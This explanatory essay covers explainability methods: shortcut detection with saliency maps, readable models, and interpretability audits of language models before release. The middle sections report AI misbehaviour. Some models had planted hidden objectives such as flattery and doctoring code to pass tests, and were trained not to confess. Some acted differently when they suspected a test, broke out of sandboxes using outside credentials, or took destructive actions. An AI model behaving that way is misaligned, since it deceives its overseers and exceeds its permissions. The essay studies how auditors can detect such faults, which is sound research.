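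Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied an image classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. This explanation highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than in the other. To find similar shortcuts across whole datasets, they developed SpRAy, which clusters the attribution maps of many images to reveal the different strategies a model uses (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). A reviewer can then inspect a few clusters instead of thousands of maps.

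In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the map would highlight the watermark even when it gave no information about the animal. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, in three versions. The first had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and explained them with five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with Lapuschkin and colleagues' settings.

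The networks trained on the uneven version learned the shortcut. Their AUC-ROC was 0.92 on images similar to the training set, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The maps hardly reflected this. Whether a test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while the type of training accounted for at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without one.

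A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because the watermark is likely to be highlighted whether or not the model has learned one. Lapuschkin and colleagues may still have been right about their classifier. Clark and colleagues also discarded the positive and negative signs of the scores, so it remains unclear whether signed maps would separate the networks better. In their experiment, the fall in performance was much clearer evidence of a shortcut than the maps were.

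### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In both of those cases, someone recognised the problem on seeing it. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs as well as the hand X-rays, and planted a striped pattern and a blurred background as well as the hospital tag. They counted a model as normal if adding any of these signals moved fewer than 10% of other images into the class associated with that signal.

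They compared maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and usually far below 0.1 for random ones. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
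| Faulty model's map of an untagged X-ray, against the normal model's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first two rows, the normal model's maps also resembled the ideal map of the tag, although that model did not rely on the tag, so a reviewer could raise a false alarm. The last row covers the case where a reviewer has only untagged X-rays. With guided backpropagation, the faulty and normal models produced very similar maps, so the reviewer would have had little sign of the fault. The other three methods produced maps that differed more, but the table does not show whether two normal models would differ as much.

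*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* criticises these measures as hard to interpret and proposes another test. The researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple shapes, then trained a classifier to identify from an explanation whether the model was faulty. When the faulty models' shortcut was a small square in the corner, the classifier was right 80% of the time from attribution maps and 89% from lists of influential training examples, against 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on images without the square. The explanations contained information about the shortcut, though often in a form people couldn't see. However, a developer needs models known to have the fault to use such a classifier, and these are hard to obtain when nobody suspects the fault.

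In Adebayo and colleagues' study of 200 people, participants rated how likely they were to recommend the dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for the faulty model were:

| Explanation | No warning about shortcuts | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (feature attribution) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

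Concept activation was the only method that helped people who had been warned. It measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as a striped pattern, that the user defines with examples. The explanations also made people who had not been warned more cautious, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3. But showing people influential training examples lowered their rating of the normal model by the same amount, so some of this caution may have been general doubt.

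Newer methods try to find shortcuts that nobody has suspected in advance. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that extracts the parts of many sound clips that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe each part, and a language model then searches the descriptions for recurring concepts. On datasets with known shortcuts, the method revealed, for example, that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause, without anyone having to suggest laughter first. Someone still has to judge whether relying on laughter is a problem.

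For images, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with maps that divide each image into segments. This helps when a shortcut appears in different places or only in some images. It would also reduce the need for experts to review large sets of maps by hand, a burden noted in *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on modifying chest X-rays to find shortcuts. These methods seem more promising than looking at maps one by one, but if the underlying explanations miss a feature such as a blurred background, combining them probably won't reveal it.

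### The case for using only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation built separately from a model cannot match it completely. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Every such explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a person relying on it may not know where. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data whose features already have a clear meaning.

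Her argument applies most directly to surrogates, whose predictions can differ from the model's. It applies less well to partial statements, which can be completely true of a network without replacing it. An example is "Switching the recorded gender changed none of 10,000 predictions." Many claims in a safety case could take this form.

McDermid and colleagues reply that developers must weigh explainability against performance. They accept that if understanding the model is essential, developers may be limited mainly to readable models, which they consider less powerful than many others. In a driverless car, explaining each decision as it is made would probably be of little use to the driver, so a more powerful model that investigators can analyse after an incident might be justifiable. Jia and colleagues take a similar view, and say that developers should prefer the readable model when it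 performs about as well. They accept Rudin's point that explanations are imperfect, and leave the final evaluation to clinical judgement.

The disagreement is largely about whether the more complex model performs better on the task. Jia and colleagues' figures are evidence that it can, since 0.923 is well above 0.827. But the random forest and the artificial neural network both did worse than logistic regression, so complexity alone did not help. The comparison also omits generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add the curves together. Jia and colleagues list these among the readable models, and one of them might have narrowed the gap. Rudin's position seems strongest for records like these, where each feature means something to a clinician, and is harder to apply to X-rays, where a single pixel has no meaning on its own.

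### Testing at another hospital

The size of the performance gap is uncertain until someone tests the models at other hospitals, because part of a complex model's advantage may come from patterns specific to one hospital. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared what can be learned from external testing and from explanations. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (another type of image network) on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

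The convolutional network still ranked patients well. Its average AUC-ROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, though the two comparisons cover different sets of findings. But a hospital also needs a cut-off score above which the network reports a finding, and the cut-offs set on the NIH data often failed. The network detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford (one of 121). Detection of an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%.

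A saliency map shows which parts of an image contributed to a score, so it cannot show that the cut-off is wrong for a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues did look for warning signs in the maps. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

Across all findings, the convolutional network's enrichment hardly changed between hospitals. It often fell for individual findings, but the transformer's shifts went in both directions, so a shift did not show whether predictions had become less reliable. The researchers also combined enrichment with measures of the network's confidence to detect errors, setting the weights with data from the training hospital. Adding enrichment never raised the AUC-ROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011 at any site. When they reset the weights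 with labelled data from each site, adding enrichment raised the AUC-ROC for detecting missed findings at Stanford (by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer) and, for the convolutional network, in Hanoi (by 0.024). It still did not help to detect false alarms. The maps had passed a randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned. But enrichment is a coarse summary of a map. A network that relied on a chest tube would score well because the tube lies inside the chest region, though a radiologist looking at the map might notice that reliance.

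External testing can also miss problems, including the one in the asthma case. If other hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma aggressively too, their records will contain the same pattern, and the model will pass the test. The harm would begin only when hospitals changed their treatment because of the model. Developers can see the problem in a readable rule before that happens. External testing can likewise miss shortcuts that barely affect accuracy, and *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* reports finding some. When a model fails at a new hospital, developers can't learn from the test result alone what to change.

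Explanations can also suggest which tests to run. If a map highlights a hospital's tag, developers can remove the tag from some X-rays, add it to others and count how many predictions change. The count is much better evidence of a shortcut than the map, but the developers might never have thought of the test without the map.

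## What does looking inside a language model add before release?

The weaning network that Jia and colleagues studied takes in 25 named features and is used to answer one question, so a reviewer can learn a lot about it from a ranking of those features. A large language model takes in text as word fragments, and people use it for almost anything. A reviewer could learn little from a list of the most influential fragments across all those uses. Reviewers also ask about problems that could arise in any task, such as deceiving users, and no input feature corresponds to deceit.

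Developers therefore rely heavily on behavioural tests, putting the model in thousands of situations and recording its responses. The results predict what the model will do for customers only if it behaves the same way with them as it does in tests. It may not if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. The company accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

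In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), compares testing a model for deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. You may learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable. He hopes researchers can detect deceit more reliably by examining the model's internal workings.

### From internal activity to a causal claim

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it. As a language model reads a text, every unit in each layer produces a number, called an activation, for each fragment. Researchers have found some units in image networks that each represent a single concept, including a car detector that responds when wheel detectors in lower layers are active. But Amodei recounts that most units in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated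 words and ideas. Researchers call this *superposition*. It lets a model represent more concepts than it has units, but makes its activations harder to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Heap and colleagues applied to random models, is meant to separate the jumble. It is an extra network that researchers train to copy the model's activations. In a common version, it turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, and then rebuilds *x* from *f*:

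*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Bf* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part is the copying error. The second part penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily, so the autoencoder learns to describe each list of activations with only a few of its very many entries active. Researchers call each entry a feature, which here means something inside the model rather than a piece of its input. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a description.

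Amodei reports that Anthropic used autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers have used this method to find concepts such as "literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be 3% at best. The features' labels are also only guesses based on examples. When Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

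Researchers next trace how features affect one another as the model responds to a single prompt, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*. Its points are the fragments of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. An arrow from one feature to another shows how much the first contributed to the second. This contribution is roughly the first feature's activity multiplied by the effect of one unit of that activity. To make this calculation possible, researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable stand-in built from features. They add error terms for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce, and remove the weakest arrows so that a person can read the rest.

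Amodei gives the example of asking a model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The hypothesis is that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. To test this, researchers can suppress the Texas feature and activate one for California instead. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to Sacramento. If the model still answers Austin, it has another way of reaching that answer that the hypothesis doesn't include.

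Interventions of this kind are better evidence than a label, but they can be crude. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature can change what the model writes, but not how much it affects the output at the strength it has in ordinary use.

An attribution graph explains how a model handled one prompt. The Dallas graph does not show that the model finds the capital of Ohio in the same way, let alone how it handles a request for legal advice. Anyone making a general claim has to say which prompts it covers, trace a fair sample of them, and show that the same intervention has the same effect throughout. Amodei writes that researchers have found only a small number of these circuits, by hand, and that a model probably contains millions. Researchers choosing which ones to trace face the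 same problem as Ribeiro and colleagues, who picked a few explained predictions to represent a whole classifier.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Amodei adds that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to measure what any tool contributed, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the objective.

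Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the search as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and doctoring code to pass tests the model couldn't pass honestly. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess using two methods, which made 56 models in all. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

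In every condition the agent could also chat with the model. These are some of the overall results:

| Additional tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a response, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
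| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are *black-box* tools, which work only with the model's inputs and outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five *white-box* tools, which use the model's internals. On the easiest models, these raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they did slightly worse than chat alone.

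Interpretability tools helped more in some individual cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation whenever somebody mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the behaviour in eight runs, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of governments and questioning the model about policy. With activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

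Evidence from inside the model can also be unhelpful or misleading. For the model that doctored code, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming competitions. The agent kept asking general coding questions and never tried the situation that would have exposed the fault. Altering activations to increase honesty often made models falsely confess to misconduct, and the agent wasted time investigating these confessions.

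The comparison may overstate how well the black-box tools work. Having the model continue raw text succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from invented documents, probably because those models produced more of the documents. A fault that developed during ordinary training would have no such documents describing it. On the hardest models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge more diffusely, and they expect stronger agents to use the tools better.

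*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides more evidence that the results depend on how researchers plant the fault. In its experiments, an agent used black-box and white-box tools to look for biases planted in a new set of models. The black-box search succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79). If faults in released models rarely show up in their text, black-box tools will probably do worse on them than on models like these. White-box tools might add more in that case, but researchers would have to test that directly.

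### Unspoken awareness in system cards

Developers have begun to use such methods on models they intend to release, and they publish the results in *system cards*, which report how they tested a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness, then repeated its behavioural audits. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding of "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up, with limited effects elsewhere.

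Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more likely to assist misuse in real conditions than its test results suggested. Or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also be present in real use, and the experiment removed a safeguard customers would have had. The original results are more trustworthy if the second interpretation is right. The suppression had little effect on awareness that the model did not put into words, so the experiment may have understated the difference.

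Anthropic estimated how often this unspoken awareness occurred in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. A third party's notes on the card explain the procedure. One page, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features for things like "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* describes how an automated system sampled transcripts during training and monitored features linked to deception and awareness of tests.

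The estimates are in *Evaluation Awareness*. In about 29% of test transcripts, the model's internals indicated that it was treating the situation as a possible test. The breakdown by turn of conversation was:

| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Internal only | 6.5% |
| Written only | 0.8% |
| Both internal and written | 0.3% |

Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness, which is the best argument in the cards for looking inside. But the internal method confirmed only about one in four of the turns where the model wrote that it suspected a test (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). If it misses unspoken awareness as often, the true rate is well above 6.5%. Anthropic judged the measured rate low enough, together with other evidence, for it to have "a reasonably comprehensive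 understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

Internal evidence can also help testers interpret behaviour they have already seen. Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Anthropic reported that the model's internals represented these actions as transgressive while it carried them out. If that interpretation is right, the problem was not simply that the model failed to recognise forbidden actions, so teaching it the rules again would probably not be enough.

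Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses these findings in a larger argument, structured as an assurance case. One of its claims is that the model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this claim with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

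In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still put the alignment risk of Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, at "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, put the risk at low. The change came after incidents in which Claude models had attacked outside systems, rather than after an inspection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low.

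The newest results are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the new measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appears to have affected a real choice. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out of it.

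| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for awareness | Sandbox scenarios in which the model used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

A reviewer might worry that Mythos 5.2 broke out less often than Mythos 5.1 because it recognised the test more often. Opus 5.5 provides some evidence against this, because it had almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1 and broke out far less. But the awareness scores and breakout rates come from different tests, so awareness in the sandbox could have followed another pattern. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection seems right, especially since Anthropic had already run a relevant experiment on Opus 4.6.

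Outsiders have checked other parts of these system cards more than the evidence from inside the models. For Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, the external findings that Anthropic cites concern the models' ability to do AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the model evaluator METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, and Help Net Security lists their testing separately from interpretability. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, notes that METR agreed that the risk is low but questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outsider's critique, points out that the AI models used as evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions.

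### Content the model could report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a part of Claude's internal activity, called the J-space, that holds content the model can put into words, whether or not it does. The researchers found it with the *Jacobian lens*, which relates internal activity to the words it would make more likely. The lens does this using a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.

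According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still chatted normally but lost its ability to do more complex reasoning. Because the researchers intervened, this is stronger evidence that Claude uses the J-space to reason than a pattern that merely accompanies reasoning would be.

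Before release, the J-space could show an inspector what a model is considering but not writing down, including a suspicion that it is being tested. But the J-space covers only part of the model. Fluent speech and the recall of simple facts do not depend on it, so a fault that works like a habit, perhaps a slight political slant in word choice, might not appear there.

Outsiders have examined this work more than most internal findings. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains comments from several experts. One of the commentaries, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two neuroscientists whose theory of the brain inspired the study. They discussed drafts with a member of the team, and their questions prompted some of the later findings. This process was closer to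 peer review than to replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* goes a little further by reproducing a small example of the lens on an open model.

### How much to expect

Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he expected interpretability to get there within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, supports the case in *On Optimism for Interpretability* with the example of an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem, and users discovered it. The example doesn't show that inspection would have caught it. In AuditBench, flattery was one of the behaviours that the agent found reliably just by chatting.

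Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more doubtful about sparse autoencoders after Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which are simple weighted sums of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Because of this and related work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes, including at identifying spurious correlations.

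These results count much more against autoencoders than against looking inside models, since a linear probe also reads activations. Defenders of autoencoders can reply that a probe finds only what somebody has labelled, whereas an autoencoder may reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The regulation example from AuditBench fits that reply, but it is a modest success because other tools found the same behaviour more often.

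Nanda (2025), who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that interpretability isn't highly reliable either, because superposition and errors in the tools prevent confident conclusions even when a model hides nothing. He also points to behavioural methods that a deceptive model might find harder to defeat, such as questioning many copies separately and looking for inconsistencies.

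Much of the discussion is about how to prove that something is absent from a model. An inspector who finds no mechanism for deception may have overlooked it. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and exclude anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for roughly 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they are meant to explain. The suggestion would work in principle, but developers are far from being able to do this before a release.

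A better reply to Nanda is that experiments on test models may overstate how well behavioural methods work on released ones. Companies put far more effort into training a released model to sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so what a released model says may be a poorer guide to its internals. The correlation in *How to train your model organism* gives this some support.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several defences, and Amodei also accepts that partial progress has value. They disagree mainly about whether interpretability can become highly reliable. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Nanda stresses that he isn't very confident in his essay's forecast of research. For models awaiting release now, the audit results support his more modest view, since no white-box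 tool in AuditBench came close to finding most of the planted behaviours.

### What a clean inspection rules out

How much a clean result should lower the probability of a hidden behaviour depends on how often the agent misses such behaviours and how often it reports one in a model that has none. AuditBench measures only the first rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. If the agent never raised false alarms and reported a clean result whenever it missed the behaviour, a clean result with the best tool, which succeeded 58% of the time, would lower a 10% probability to about 4.5%. For the hardest models, where success averaged 22.2% across tools, it would lower the probability only to 8%. Any false alarms would make these reductions smaller.

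Finding no sign of a fault can be stronger evidence when the question is narrow. If a method has detected a particular kind of deception in models known to have it, and detects none in the model being tested across a wide range of prompts, that is some evidence against that kind of deception on similar prompts. It is little evidence against a fault that the method has never detected in any model.

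Developers could make such results more informative by planting faults in copies of the model they are about to release. They would give auditors these copies mixed with unaltered ones, without saying which were which. This would measure how often auditors miss faults and raise false alarms on nearly the same model as the one awaiting approval. The unaltered copies might have faults of their own, so some apparent false alarms would need investigation. And if planted faults leave clearer traces than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues suspect, the test would still underestimate how often auditors miss natural faults.

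## Does explaining one prediction help the person who must act on it?

Even after developers have thoroughly inspected a model before release, someone has to decide what to do with each prediction. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from intensive care and emergency medicine at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers asked the intensive care staff to imagine an alarm warning of imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been concerned might have one. Clinicians repeatedly said they wanted to know which features had produced the output, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

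Researchers have several methods for explaining a single prediction. But experiments on whether these explanations help people make better decisions have mostly had disappointing results.

### Three methods

LIME imitates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues weight each altered copy of the input by

exp(−*D*² / σ²)

where *D* is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts about 2%. The user also sets the maximum number of features in the explanation. To test the method, Ribeiro and colleagues trained readable classifiers that could use at most ten features for any one prediction, so that they knew the right answer. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average.

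LIME generates the copies at random, so a second run can give different scores for the same patient. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, because distant copies have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME several times would show how much the scores vary, but a clinician answering an alarm has no time to do this, so the software would have to.

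SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds the patient's features one at a time. Suppose a weaning model uses only alertness and breathing volume. Its average output is 0.30, and its output for one patient is 0.80. If the model had only her alertness to go on, the output would be 0.50, and with only her breathing volume it would be 0.40. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first:

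| Order | Alertness adds | Breathing volume adds |
|---|---|---|
| Alertness first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Breathing volume first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They sum to 0.50, which is exactly the rise from 0.30 to 0.80. For *M* features, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

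where *S* runs over every set of the other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. With two features, both weights are one half. With the 25 features of Jia and colleagues' weaning network, an exact calculation would need the expected output for over 33 million sets.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that only one additive method of scoring features has three properties at once. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present.

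These properties do not guarantee that a clinician can answer her question from the scores. Suppose she suspects that the sensor for breathing volume has slipped. She might subtract that reading's score of 0.20 from the output of 0.80 and expect 0.60 without it. The output would actually be 0.50, which is what alertness gives alone. The two readings together raise the output by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP divides this extra amount equally between them. If the hospital treats anything above 0.55 as "ready", she would wrongly conclude that the prediction would still be "ready" without the doubtful reading.

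It is also hard to work out what the model would output with "only her alertness". Most models cannot run with readings missing, so the software typically fills the gaps with values from other patients and averages the results. To simplify this, it often treats the features as independent. It may then create patients who could not exist, for example with a mean blood pressure higher than the systolic pressure, and the scores depend partly on the model's outputs for them.

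A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have been offered it with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered input, *y′* is the output the person wants, and *d* measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to *y′*.

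The choice of distance measure, *d*, greatly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, they looked for changes that would have produced an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, he would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. When they divided each change by how much that feature typically varies, he would have needed the same grade average but an exam score of 34.9.

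In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for two black students changed their exam scores and also changed their race to white. That is evidence that the predictions for those students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a prediction depends.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

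None of these methods tests whether the prediction is correct. If the patient in the Shapley example fails without the ventilator, her scores will still be 0.30 and 0.20, because they account for the model's output of 0.80 and are calculated without using her outcome.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions of Inception, an image network, for a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. The network's top answer was electric guitar, with a probability of 0.32, while acoustic guitar got 0.24. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both types of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues write, without treating it as a problem, that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even though the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the network isn't behaving unreasonably.

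That may be a fair conclusion about the classifier, but it is little help to someone who has to decide whether this guitar is electric. Seeing a sensible reason for the wrong answer might make her more inclined to accept it. An explanation that lists alertness and breathing volume can mislead a clinician in the same way, because she would expect to see those whether or not the patient is ready.

Explanations can still expose some errors. If the feature with the highest score is a hospital's tag or a reading the clinician knows is false, she has a good reason to distrust the prediction. But many wrong predictions come from sensible features that happen to be misleading for a particular patient.

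### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the results disagreed. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan refusal, with bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

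To measure how often explanation methods disagree, Krishna and colleagues applied six of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on tables, news text and photographs. They calculated the share of top features that two methods had in common and, as a stricter measure, the share that also held the same position in both lists. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure. For a network trained on criminal defendants' records, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

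For photographs, the agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the image pieces they scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

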